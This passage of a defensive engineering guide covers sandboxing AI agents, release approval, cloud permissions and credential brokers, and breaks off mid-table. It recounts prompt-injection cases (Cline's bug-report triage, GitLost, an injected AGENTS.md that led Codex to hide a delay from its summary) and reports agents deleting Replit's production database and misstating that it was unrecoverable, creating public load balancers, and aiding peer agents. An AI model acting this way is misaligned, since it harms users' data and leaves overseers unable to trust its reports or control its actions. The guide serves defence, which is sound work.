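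A sandbox that someone creates directly doesn't get the same protection. Kubernetes gives it a token as usual unless its configuration turns this off. Agent Sandbox's *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* presents a directly created sandbox as a basic building block that the creator has to combine with separate network rules.

Updates to a template can also take effect later than an administrator expects. A change to its network rules applies to existing sandboxes as well as new ones. But if the administrator replaces a vulnerable image, sandboxes already in use keep the old one. Sandboxes waiting in the pool also keep it by default, so the next user to claim a sandbox may get the vulnerable image. The administrator can set the pool to replace waiting sandboxes immediately, but has to end the claimed ones separately.

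#### Isolation the project leaves to others

Agent Sandbox does not itself isolate code from the node's kernel. According to its documentation, the project delegates that isolation, so the template has to select gVisor or Kata Containers to provide it. Red Hat warns that without Kata the project is not a hardened security boundary, but Red Hat sells a product based on Kata and doesn't discuss gVisor in the same article.

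The choice also depends on where the cluster runs. Podala Narasimha found that in late 2026 Google's managed Kubernetes service offered gVisor and a managed version of Agent Sandbox, and Microsoft's offered Kata. Amazon's customers had to install and update either runtime themselves.

Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* describes an optional policy that rejects any sandbox that lacks gVisor or uses privileged containers, shared directories from the node, service account tokens, or containers without memory and processor limits. The policy checks the short-lived containers that prepare a pod as well as the main ones, because an attacker could otherwise hide a privileged container among the short-lived ones. The project tests the policy against a real API server with one sandbox that meets the rules and 17 that each break one. This is better evidence than most published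 policies offer, but it shows only that the policy rejects the configurations it was designed to reject.

The policy covers sandbox records but not ordinary pods. An agent that can create pods can avoid it, so the namespace still needs the restricted Pod Security Standard. A refusal can also be hard to notice, because when someone makes a claim on a template that breaks the rules, the API server accepts the claim and then refuses the sandbox, and the error appears in the controller's log.

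### Separate namespaces, machines or clusters

All the limits described so far depend on the control plane. An attacker who takes it over, for example with a stolen administrator credential or through a flaw in the API server, can change roles, delete policies and start any workload. Podala Narasimha assumes the control plane is trustworthy, so the paper's guarantees don't cover this case. The damage depends on what else that control plane manages.

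| Where the agents run | What code can reach after escaping a container | What a compromised control plane exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A separate namespace | A node that may also run production pods | Every workload and secret in the cluster, including production |
| Separate machines in the same cluster | A node with other agents and the cluster's helper programs | Every workload and secret in the cluster, including production |
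| A separate cluster | A node in the agents' cluster | The agents' workloads and secrets, and any outside system whose credentials the cluster holds |

A namespace is mainly a boundary for permissions. The scheduler may put an agent's pod on the same node as the shop's payment service, and an agent that escapes its container could then read the payment service's memory and secrets. Superuser's account of the panel on agent isolation describes how an attacker could move from there across the cluster and eventually compromise the control plane. A namespace alone is reasonable for an agent that runs no generated code and has only narrowly scoped tools.

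Running agents on their own nodes keeps production secrets from an agent that only manages to escape its container. In a well-configured cluster, a node's credentials give access only to the secrets that pods on that node use. But clusters usually run monitoring and networking programs on every node, and some of these have powerful service accounts that an escaped agent could use. An administrator should check which of these programs run on the agents' nodes.

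The cluster also has to enforce where the agents' pods run, because marking the agents' machines to keep ordinary pods away does not keep the agents' pods off production machines. On Google's service, Agent Sandbox's optional policy rejects any sandbox that isn't set to run on the gVisor machines. An attacker who controls the control plane can start a pod on any node, so separate machines don't help in that case.

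Running agents in a separate cluster gives production its own API server, database and administrators. Operators can also shut down or rebuild the agents' cluster without interrupting service to customers. If the cluster that OpenAI had to rebuild in July had also run the company's products, responders would have had to choose between containing the agents and keeping the products available.

A separate cluster costs more to run, so it is worth using mainly when agents run code that an attacker may have influenced, or when the agents are being tested for hacking skills. Credentials have to be separated too. Hugging Face had separate clusters, but in July a credential that a worker could read let agents move from one to another. A shared release pipeline or cloud administrator account can connect two clusters in the same way.

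An operations agent is the hardest kind to keep out of production, because its job is to make changes there. Podala Narasimha allows for running such an agent in a management cluster that administers the others. If that cluster stores an administrator credential for each of them, its control plane becomes the most valuable target in the organization. It would be safer to give the agent's tools a narrow role in each production cluster and let each API server apply its own policies to their requests.

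## Letting agents propose releases without making them

Rules inside a cluster usually exempt the release pipeline because it must be able to change production. An agent without cluster credentials can therefore still decide what runs there if it can edit the files the pipeline uses. The usual solution is to let the agent propose changes that someone else approves and releases. This works only if the agent cannot alter the approval or the release itself.

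### How permission to edit becomes permission to deploy

A release pipeline follows the steps listed in its definition, a file usually kept in the same repository as the source code. If an agent edits the definition and the pipeline runs the edited version, the agent's commands run with whatever credentials the pipeline has. Editing a build script has the same effect, as in the four-identity example, and so does editing a test, since tests are programs too.

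Dependencies, the outside libraries that a program needs, are easy to overlook. Many package installers run a script that each library supplies, so one new line in a list of dependencies can make the build machine run code that nobody at the company has read.

Security researcher Adnan Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* uses the term "poisoned pipeline execution" for attacks that trigger a pipeline to steal credentials or tamper with its output. Such an attack can work before anyone merges the attacker's change if the pipeline also runs on proposals, as Hugging Face's did in July. The code-hosting service GitHub limits this risk from outsiders by giving pipelines read-only permissions by default when a proposal comes from a fork, a copy of the repository under another account. But coding agents often work on a branch of the original repository, where pipelines can normally use the repository's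 secrets.

### From proposal to release

Suppose an agent at the online shop rewrites the calculation of delivery charges. The shop can divide the work into four steps, each with different permissions:

1. The agent saves its change to a separate branch and opens a pull request to merge it into the main branch. Its credential can't write to the main branch.
2. A temporary machine runs the tests. The machine has no deployment credentials and can't write to any cache that a release will read, so the agent's code has little to gain there.
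3. Someone other than the agent reads the change and approves that exact version. If the agent edits it afterwards, the approval lapses.
4. A release job with its own identity builds an image from the approved source, signs it and deploys it. The job follows the definition on the main branch, and the agent can't start it with settings of its own choosing.

A passing test means less if the agent could edit the test. An agent that can't fix a bug may weaken the test that reveals it, so reviewers should check changes to tests as closely as changes to the code. The team can also run the main branch's existing tests against the new code.

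The release job shouldn't reuse an image from the test machine, because the agent's code ran there. But a newly built image hasn't been tested, so the shop should test it and then deploy that same image.

### Protected branches and deployment environments

Administrators can protect a branch so that the hosting service accepts only changes that meet conditions such as approval and passing tests. This works only if the agent can't edit the protection rules, use an account exempt from them, or supply the approval itself. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but it identifies authors only by account, so an agent with access to two accounts can open a pull request with one and approve it with the other.

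A coding agent on a developer's laptop can easily end up able to approve its own work. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) points out that such an agent usually runs as the user, so it has no separate identity to which a stricter approval policy could apply. Even if the agent submits its work through a bot account, it can approve that work in the developer's name if it can also use her logged-in tools. The team can avoid this by keeping the approving account's login off any machine the agent can control.

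A deployment environment is a named destination, such as production, with its own credentials and rules. The hosting service gives a job the credentials only if the job meets the rules, which may require a person's approval or allow releases only from the protected branch. The agent must not be able to edit these rules or access another copy of the credentials, such as one an administrator saved for the whole repository before setting up the environment.

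### Letting the cluster fetch approved configuration

A conventional pipeline sends changes to the cluster, so it needs a credential that can change production. With GitOps, a program in the cluster, such as Argo CD or Flux, watches a repository of configuration files and changes the cluster to match the approved branch. This means neither the pipeline nor an agent that maintains the configuration needs a credential for the cluster.

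Podala Narasimha recommends that agents make changes through GitOps pull requests where possible, because these provide review, a history and a way to undo mistakes. When the admission policy in his paper blocks an agent from deleting a workload, the agent gets an error message with instructions to open a pull request instead. Undoing a merged change restores the old configuration, but not data the change destroyed.

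For GitOps to prevent an agent from making releases itself, the agent must not be able to merge into the watched branch or change which branch the program watches. The branch setting is often an ordinary record in the cluster, so an operations agent with broad editing rights could point the program at its own branch. The agent must also not be able to replace an approved image. If the configuration identifies an image only by a label such as "latest", anyone who can move the label in the registry can change what runs. Identifying the image by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, prevents this.

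The program that fetches the configuration usually has broad permissions because it has to create whatever the files describe. It may need an exemption from some admission policies, but the ban on privileged containers should still apply, in case a reviewer overlooks one in a long file.

### Planning and applying infrastructure changes

Many companies also keep descriptions of their databases, networks and cloud accounts in files, and use a tool such as HashiCorp's Terraform to make the real systems match. The plan command compares the files with what exists and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. The apply command makes the changes. An agent can write the files, a reviewer can read the plan, and a separate identity can apply it.

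The Terraform plan may show more than the edit does. Changing one database setting can force Terraform to delete the database and create a new, empty one. A reviewer might not guess this from a one-line edit, but the plan lists it as a replacement.

The agent must be unable to replace the plan between approval and application. Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, and it rejects the plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. A pipeline that makes a new plan after approval may apply changes that nobody has reviewed.

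Making a Terraform plan also carries some risk. Terraform needs credentials to inspect the existing infrastructure, and its configuration files can specify plugins or outside programs that run during planning. If an agent wrote those files and nobody has reviewed them, planning can run the agent's code with those credentials. Even read-only access may expose passwords, because Terraform's record of the infrastructure often contains them in plain text. Before running a plan, a cautious team would check that the files use only approved plugins and call no outside programs.

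### How a bug report could lead to a release

In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding agent, added a pipeline job in which Claude sorted new bug reports on its public GitHub repository. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and that the agent reading it had a shell. Its permissions only let it read the repository and write to bug reports, but its job shared a cache with the job that published nightly releases. An attacker could plant instructions in a report that made the agent leave altered files in the cache. The release job would then load those files and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

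Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. The company removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool, so the exposed token kept working. On 17 February, someone used it to publish an unauthorized version of the tool that also installed another open-source program. According to Rizwan, the version contained no malicious code, and Cline replaced it after about eight hours.

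*Clinejection*, Khan's account of the flaw, also reports that the nightly release credentials had the same authority as the production ones. Even if Cline had fully protected its production environment, the nightly job would still have been a way to publish to the same users.

### Signed images and proof of origin

A signature shows that someone with access to a particular key signed an image and that nobody has changed it since. For this to protect a cluster, the agent must be unable to use the key or edit the rule that makes the cluster check signatures. Build steps that run code from the repository should not have the key either, because the agent may have written some of that code.

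A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source code and pipeline run that produced an image or package. A cluster can use it to reject any image that the release pipeline did not build from the protected branch. An image that the pipeline built from an agent's unapproved branch would then fail the check, even if its signature were valid. The build service has to create the record outside the steps that run the repository's code, so that the agent cannot write or alter it.

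Cline now publishes its command-line tool with such attestations and has stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Removing those tokens would have prevented the February release. Requiring attestations would have exposed it only if users' software checked for them.

Attestations might not have revealed a release built with altered cached files. The correct pipeline would have built it from the correct source, so the attestation would have been accurate even though the package contained an attacker's code. Cline has also stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, which prevents altered files from entering a release this way.

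### GitHub's design for agents in pipelines

GitHub's Agentic Workflows let developers describe a task in ordinary language, such as sorting bug reports or proposing corrections to documentation, and have an agent do it in a pipeline. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that assumes the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

The agent runs in a container inside a virtual machine, behind a firewall. Other containers hold the credentials for the model and for GitHub, and they pass on the agent's requests. The agent can read from GitHub, but the system stores any changes it proposes until the agent has finished. Automatic checks then reject types of change that the developer hasn't allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links. According to htekdev, an AI agent focused on security must also approve the proposals.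 Separate jobs with write permission carry out the remaining proposals. Because the agent stops before the checks begin, it can't see a refusal and try again with different wording.

One of the trusted containers, the gateway that starts the agent's tools, has access to the virtual machine's container engine. An attacker who took over the gateway could therefore probably control the whole virtual machine, including the containers that hold the credentials.

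Developers can also weaken the design through its settings. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations merge pull requests automatically. An agent in such a workflow still has read-only permissions, but its changes may reach the main branch without anyone's approval. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that workflows triggered by pull requests ignore those from forks by default. This default doesn't protect a workflow that reads bug reports, which outsiders can submit directly to a public repository.

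SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that on 7 July Noma Security disclosed such an attack. Its researchers planted instructions in a public bug report. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, the agent then read a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The workflow allowed the agent to propose comments, so holding its changes for a separate job did not prevent the leak. An agent that reads strangers' reports should have access only to the repository where those reports appear. In March, GitHub had said it planned controls to distinguish public repositories from private ones.

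Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security tested pipeline agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories, using the vendors' default settings. Anthropic's pipeline disclosed secrets, and Meged found new ways to obtain them after each fix. He mainly blamed the way separate decisions combined. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, and a later step published the output by default. A team that tests each check alone could miss this, so it should also test what an outsider can learn or change through the whole pipeline.

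### Replit's deleted database

Agents have also damaged production systems with no attacker involved. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

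Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the company's agent had deleted the data and called this "unacceptable". He said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. The company also improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. According to NDTV, Masad promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would investigate what had happened.

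SaaStr writes that it had not realized its preview and development versions used the same database. It also says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but these were only instructions to the model. Without permission to write to the production database, the agent could not have deleted the data even if it had ignored every warning.

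Replit has since removed that permission. The agent can change the development database and, for most applications, read a copy of the production one. When the user publishes the application, Replit checks changes to the database's structure, warns about any that could remove data, and waits for approval. Users still have to read the prompts carefully, because if they rename a column and don't confirm the new name when asked, Replit drops the data in it.

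The published application also has its own connection to the production database, and the agent may have written much of the application's code. Once published, that code could delete live data, even though the agent itself can't. Approving a release therefore means approving what the new code may do, as well as the listed database changes.

### Amazon's disputed outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Decoder summarized the report. Amazon published a reply that blamed user error, and its account differs from the newspaper's on several points.

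| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the outage | 13 hours | Brief, with no figure given |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment | A misconfigured role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool |
| What it affected | A system that customers used | One service for tracking costs, in one of 39 regions |
| Other outages | At least one more involving Amazon's AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

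The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Amazon knows its own systems better but has a product to defend, and it didn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment. A spokesperson told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that users configure which actions it may take. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake but objects that an AI agent made this one.

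Both explanations can be true, since an agent can make a poor decision and a misconfigured role can let it carry that decision out. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This would help whether the mistake came from an engineer or from Kiro, as long as the reviewer could see beforehand that the change would delete the environment.

### Who gives the second approval

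Requiring approval achieves little if the reviewer doesn't read the change. An agent can produce pull requests faster than a person can check them, and a long list encourages people to skim. Many reviewers will start with the agent's summary, which may be wrong or deliberately incomplete.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this problem using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The researchers gave Codex a small project that used a malicious library. When the library ran, it wrote a file of instructions that Codex treated as part of the project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its pull request summary. OpenAI responded that the attack did not add much to the existing risk of a compromised library. That is fair about the initial compromise, since the attacker could already run code,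 but the test also shows why reviewers need to see a list of changes generated by the hosting service rather than rely on the agent's summary.

A second agent can review every line without getting tired, but text that misled the agent that wrote the change may also mislead the reviewer. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found a workflow at OpenAI in which a file left by one agent run could manipulate a second agent. The agents in the July intrusion also tended to help their peers, so an AI reviewer should not exchange messages with the agent whose work it reviews.

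Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's proposals is harmful, and a reviewing agent misses a tenth of the harmful ones. If the two agents' errors are independent, about one proposal in ten thousand will be harmful and get through. If planted text both causes the harmful proposals and leads the reviewer to accept them, that number stays close to one in a thousand. Using a different model for the reviewer may make the errors less similar, but a team would have to test this with attacks aimed at both models.

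The second approval counts only if the author can neither use the reviewer's identity nor choose the reviewer. An AI reviewer also needs a fresh workspace and instructions from the protected branch, so that the proposal cannot change how the reviewer judges it. Any reviewer must see the actual change and, for infrastructure, the plan the release job will apply.

A team can reserve human review for the changes that could do the most damage, such as edits to pipeline definitions, new dependencies, wider permissions and deletions. Fixed rules can flag these changes by the files they touch or the operations in the plan, and text planted to manipulate an AI can't change how those rules apply. AI reviewers and automated tests can handle more of the routine changes, especially those that are easy to undo.

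The developer who gave the agent its task can catch many of its mistakes, but she may share its misunderstanding of the task or have asked for a harmful change herself. If a company wants two people to be responsible for every production change, it should count her as the author and have a colleague approve the release.

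## Cloud credentials and network routes out of the sandbox

Reviewing every release does little good if an agent can skip the pipeline and change the cloud account directly. That account controls the machines, networks and storage that the online shop's cluster runs on. A program with enough permissions in the account can replace a node without sending a request to the Kubernetes API server. Code in a sandbox can get those permissions by finding a credential or by reaching another system that has one.

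### How a program gets cloud authority

The oldest method is a stored key, which is a long-lived password that a program uses, saved in a file, a setting or an image. Any code that can read the key can copy it, and the copy usually works from any computer until someone cancels the key.

An agent that builds a container image may accidentally include a settings file containing a key. Deleting the file in a later build step doesn't remove it from the image, because an earlier layer still contains it. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 images containing decoy keys on public registries. In the first 100 images, the median time before someone used the AWS key was 51 seconds.

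The attackers waited longer to exploit the keys for AI services. They tested the OpenAI keys, left them mostly unused for weeks and then emptied the account. Keys that expired after an hour would have prevented most of that spending, but not the first calls to AWS. Narrow permissions also helped, since nobody used the restricted keys to run a model.

Cloud machines can also get credentials from a metadata service at a fixed network address reachable only from the machine itself. An administrator assigns a role to the machine, and the service supplies temporary credentials for that role. Nobody has to save a key, but the service normally can't identify which program on the machine sent a request. A container on the machine may also be able to reach the service, depending on the provider and the network settings. Generated code in that container could then act with the machine's role, even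 if its own pod has no permissions.

Short-lived credentials tied to a service account allow two pods on the same machine to have different cloud roles. The cluster issues a signed token that names the pod's service account, and the cloud provider exchanges it for a credential that typically lasts about an hour. Turning off the pod's automatic token for the API server may not remove its cloud access, because cloud providers often deliver that access separately.

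| Source of authority | Code that can usually obtain the credential |
|---|---|
| Key stored in the sandbox | Any code that can read the file or setting |
| Metadata service | Any program on the machine, and often code in its containers |
| Credential tied to a service account | Any code in a pod that runs as that account |
| Key held outside the sandbox by a broker | None, although code in the sandbox can ask the broker to use it |

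Making credentials expire does little to protect them from code already running in the same environment. According to Docker, attackers altered Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, in March 2026. For about 12 hours, the altered version searched the memory of build machines for cloud credentials and Kubernetes tokens. An attacker who acted at once could have used even a credential with only ten minutes left. A sandbox for generated code should therefore have no cloud role, no stored keys and no network route to the metadata service.

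### Permission boundaries and explicit refusals

An agent that manages infrastructure needs some cloud permissions. Kubernetes roles can only add permissions, but the large cloud providers also let administrators set limits that a broad role can't override.

On AWS, a permission boundary limits what an identity's role can allow but grants nothing by itself. Suppose the shop's operations agent has a role that lets it read logs, restart machines and edit other roles. Its boundary covers reading logs, restarting machines and deleting backups. The agent can read logs and restart machines, because only those two actions appear in both lists.

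An explicit refusal overrides any permission. If the shop explicitly refuses restarts of the payment machines, the agent can restart every machine except those. An identity's effective permissions are usually those that both its role and its boundary allow, minus any explicit refusals.

AWS also lets administrators attach permissions to a resource, such as a storage folder. These permissions can sometimes give a program access outside its boundary, but they don't override an explicit refusal. A refusal is therefore the safer way to block an action that an agent must never take, such as deleting the backups.

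A rule that denies an agent access is useful only if the agent can't remove it. An organization can divide its systems among several AWS accounts and set these rules from a central management account, so that even an administrator of one of the other accounts can't lift them. The rules don't restrict the management account itself, so agents should not run there.

### Permissions that let a workload widen its own limits

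Some cloud permissions are dangerous because a program can use them to change the rules that restrict it. An administrator might grant such a permission for a single routine task without noticing that it allows this.

| Permission | What a workload could do with it | Limit to set elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Edit roles | Add permissions to its own role or to one it can use | A boundary on every role and a refusal against removing it |
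| Assign a role to a new machine | Run its code there with that role's permissions | A short list of roles it may assign |
| Change firewall rules | Open connections that the network previously blocked | A refusal that covers the sandbox's own network |
| Create public load balancers | Let outsiders connect to internal machines | An account-wide ban, with named exceptions |
| Change logging | Hide later actions from investigators | Copies of the logs in a separate account |

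Assigning a role to a machine is the cloud equivalent of choosing a pod's service account. The reach calculation should therefore include every role the agent can assign, even if it can't edit any of them.

An agent that creates roles as part of its job should be able to create them only with an approved permissions boundary attached, and it should not be able to edit or remove that boundary later. Otherwise, the agent could create a role with wider permissions than its own and then use it.

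Firewall and load balancer permissions don't grant access to data, so reviewers can easily underestimate their risk. In July, OpenAI's agents used such permissions to create public load balancers. An operations agent may have a good reason to adjust an internal load balancer, and an organization can allow that while banning public ones.

Cloud rules often identify resources by their labels. A rule might let an agent change anything marked "test", for example. An agent that can also edit labels could mark a production database as a test system and then change it. Permission to edit those labels should therefore be treated like permission to edit roles.

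Changing the logs gives a workload no new access, but it makes the workload's other actions harder to detect and undo. Copies in a separate account preserve the record up to the moment someone turns logging off. Responders can then learn of the gap in the record from an alert on any change to logging.

### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

Many agents need to use outside services that require a key. A broker lets an agent do this without ever having the key. It runs outside the sandbox and adds the credential to the agent's requests as they leave. Lens' *Credential Bindings* sets out the steps in one such product:

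1. A proxy, the program through which the sandbox's traffic passes, compares the request's destination with its rules and selects a credential.
2. It ends the encrypted connection from the agent, using a certificate that the sandbox trusts, so that it can read and change the request.
3. It adds the credential to the request's header, the part that carries information such as login details.
4. It opens a new encrypted connection to the real service and forwards the request.
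5. It returns the reply to the agent.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar arrangement for Docker Sandboxes. The agent sees a placeholder, and a proxy on the developer's machine replaces it with the real key. If a planted instruction told the agent to print its key or save it in a public file, the agent would reveal only the placeholder. An attacker also can't steal the key from the sandbox and use it after the sandbox is gone.

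The secret can still leak into the sandbox. A service might repeat the request's headers, including the key, in an error message. When developers set up a key for a service of their own choosing, Docker masks the key in the service's replies, but warns that it can't recognize every altered form. A kit (a packaged configuration for an agent) can also turn off the placeholder for some logins and receive the real token.

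#### What a broker doesn't prevent

The agent can still use the credential for anything the broker and the service permit. Suppose the shop's agent has brokered access to GitHub to open pull requests, but the token behind the broker can also delete branches. If the agent follows a planted instruction to delete one, the proxy adds the real token to the request and GitHub deletes the branch, even though the token stays secret.

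Docker's treatment of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign their code, has the same limit. By default, Docker Sandboxes can connect the sandbox to the program that holds these keys on the developer's machine. Code in the sandbox can't copy a key, but it can request signatures from that program. An agent could therefore sign a change in the developer's name, and the signature would be valid.

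A broker that selects credentials only by destination gives the agent every permission the credential has at that destination. A narrower broker could accept requests to open a pull request and reject everything else, but someone has to define the permitted actions and update them as the service changes. Giving the broker a token with fewer permissions is often simpler, and the two measures work well together.

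Docker makes a stored key available to all of a developer's sandboxes unless she limits it to one. Without that limit, a sandbox that only needs to run tests may be able to use a key she saved for a different project.

Brokers are also attractive targets because they hold many credentials and receive requests from untrusted code. A broker should run where the agent can't change its rules, and it should hold only the credentials needed for current tasks.

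### The Docker Sandboxes flaw of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw that let a malicious kit send a developer's real key to an attacker. The flaw was in the broker's rule for deciding where a key could go, not in the virtual machine. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found it and described it in the company's *CVE-2026-136998*.

A kit lists the services it uses and the internet addresses that should receive each key. From version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker asked the developer to approve the list in a third-party kit and saved her answer. But according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026), the broker checked later requests only to see whether she had approved the service. It then sent the key to whatever addresses the current version of the kit listed,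 even if she had not approved them.

Kennedy tested this with a dummy key. He approved a kit that named only Anthropic's address, then replaced it with a version that named his own test server. The next time he created a sandbox, Docker did not ask for approval, and the broker sent the key to his server unencrypted. The earlier approval still applied even after he deleted the original sandbox.

Other safeguards failed along with the main one. A new version of the kit could add the attacker's server to the sandbox's list of permitted destinations without asking the developer. The log recorded an allowed connection but didn't show that the broker had added a key to it. Developers who used third-party kits during those weeks therefore can't use the log to confirm that their keys are safe.

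An earlier edition of Docker's credentials guide hinted at the problem. Docker called the saved approval "only an approval record" and wrote that its presence authorized the login method. It also wrote that it would ask again if a kit requested addresses the approval didn't cover, but it did not ask again in Kennedy's test. According to the current guide, the saved addresses control where the broker can send a key.

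The flaw resembles the one in Hardy's compiler. The developer let the broker use her authority for one purpose, and the kit's author was able to choose another. The author needed only her one approval and a changed line in a later version, and did not have to break into her computer.

No attacks had been reported when Docker released the fix, and Kennedy tested only one of the 13 services that shared the affected code. He rated the flaw 6.9 out of 10 on the current severity scale, while Docker rated it 5.6. They disagreed about whether to count harm to the account behind a stolen key. That harm is most of what matters to a developer deciding how quickly to update, so Kennedy's rating is more useful.

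Version 0.55.0 limits each key to its approved addresses. Updating doesn't cancel a key that an attacker has already copied. PCQuest advises users to replace any keys that may have leaked and to check their bills and repositories for unexpected activity. Identifying a kit by a fingerprint of its contents, as cautious teams do with images, would also keep a changed version from replacing the approved one unnoticed.

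NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends asking the user every time an action would break a sandbox's normal limits, and rejects letting one approval cover later runs. It also warns that people who see too many prompts start accepting them without reading. For routine use of a key, the better compromise is to ask once, allow only what the developer approved, and ask again when the request changes.

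### Why an allowlist grants more than it names

An allowlist names the destinations a sandbox may contact. Administrators usually judge each entry by what data could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that this overlooks what the destination can reach. If an agent takes over a permitted service, it gains that service's network connections and credentials. GitLab's main example is the package service that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet in July.

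An agent can sometimes reach outside the sandbox through a service without taking the service over. Some services fetch web pages or send messages for their users, and an agent can ask them to do so. Others serve many customers at the same address, so a filter that allows the address allows traffic to every customer's account. This is why Claude Cowork's filter let files through to an attacker's Anthropic account.

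Broad allowlist entries make this worse. Docker warns that its default allowlist permits every address ending in googleapis.com, which includes many Google services besides Google's AI models. A developer who wants her agent to use just one of those models might also be letting it connect to Google's file storage.

Tool servers deserve the same scrutiny. In Docker Sandboxes, a tool server that the developer runs locally operates outside the virtual machine, with the permissions of the developer's computer. If one of its tools can read any file on that computer, the agent can use that tool to read those files without a network connection of its own.

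### A sandbox, a package mirror and the internet

Suppose the online shop lets a sandbox contact only a package mirror, an internal service that keeps copies of public software libraries. The sandbox reaches the mirror directly, and indirectly reaches everything the mirror can contact, everything those systems can contact, and so on. An administrator can find all these systems by following each permitted connection until no new system appears, much as in the earlier calculation for identities.

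The table assumes the worst case, in which the agent fully controls the mirror.

| What the mirror can do | Direct reach | Indirect reach |
|---|---|---|
| Contact any internet address | Mirror | The whole internet |
| Contact any internet address and use a key to the shop's backups | Mirror | The whole internet and the backups |
| Contact two public package registries | Mirror | Those two registries |
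| Contact nothing, because a separate job delivers packages to it | Mirror | None |

The sandbox's allowlist is identical in all four rows, so an auditor who read only the allowlist would rate every version the same. The first two, however, offer little protection against an agent that can control the mirror.

Strictly, the search in the third row should continue past public registries, because they have connections of their own. Stopping there is reasonable if taking over a major registry seems far harder than taking over the shop's mirror. But an agent could publish the shop's private code as a package on a public registry, so the shop should permit only downloads.

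Even the setup in the last row leaves a route that a map of outward connections can miss. Suppose a second sandbox installs libraries from the same mirror, and network rules prevent the two sandboxes from contacting each other. If the first can replace a library on the mirror, the second may still download and run the replacement. A firewall controls which machine may open a connection, but data can flow in either direction once the connection is open.

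### Closing the indirect routes

Making the mirror read-only for sandboxes closes the route between them, unless an agent gets around the restriction. A separate job, with an identity no sandbox can use, should add and check packages. GitLab also recommends blocking every function that isn't needed to download packages, including administration, configuration and renewing login tokens. This leaves an agent fewer functions to search for flaws.

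Each run should have its own short-lived credential for the mirror. Responders can then cancel one agent's access without stopping the others, and they can tell from the mirror's log which run made each request. The agent must not be able to reach the service that issues these credentials, or it could issue itself a new one after responders cancel the first.

The mirror should connect out only to the registries it copies from. A firewall outside the mirror should enforce this limit, because it can keep doing so even if an agent takes over the mirror and changes its settings. GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the internet, which also means fixing its flaws just as quickly.

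Monitoring works unusually well on a mirror because its normal traffic is repetitive. Most connections are short, most downloads are small and most requests succeed. GitLab suggests alerting on large outbound transfers, connections that stay open, attempts to use administrative functions, and repeated requests for packages that don't exist. A patient agent could keep its traffic within the normal pattern, so these alerts can't replace the limits on the mirror.

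The sandbox also needs a second network control that the workload can't edit, because the first may have gaps. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists two examples in Docker Sandboxes from June 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes an allowlist that covered web traffic but not DNS lookups, which translate internet names into addresses. A program could therefore send data out of the sandbox by hiding it in the names it looked up. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a block on ICMP, traffic used mainly for network diagnostics, that was missing from existing networks after the container engine restarted.

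A firewall around the host could have stopped the diagnostic traffic in the second case. The first case is harder to block because the lookups passed through the host's normal DNS service. NVIDIA recommends limiting sandboxes to trusted DNS services, but a trusted service that forwards every lookup would still let data out. The service has to refuse lookups for names the sandbox doesn't need.

A second firewall around the sandbox adds little if the same credential can change both the inner and outer firewalls. An agent that stole a cloud administrator's key could open both in two requests. The shop should manage the outer firewall from an account that no agent or build machine can use, and explicitly deny changes from anywhere else. The connection test for a cluster's network rules is also worth running here after each update or restart, since the written rules looked correct in both of Docker's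 June flaws.

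## Protecting the agent's own settings and limiting how it starts other agents

An agent that can't change a firewall or a cloud role may still be able to loosen its limits by editing a file that its harness reads. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it can act on that file with permissions the agent's code doesn't have. An agent that can start a second agent with looser settings can get around its limits without editing its own settings.

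### Settings that take effect outside the sandbox

Coding agents keep many of their settings in ordinary files, often in the project directory where the agent works.

| Setting | What it does | What a harmful edit could do |
|---|---|---|
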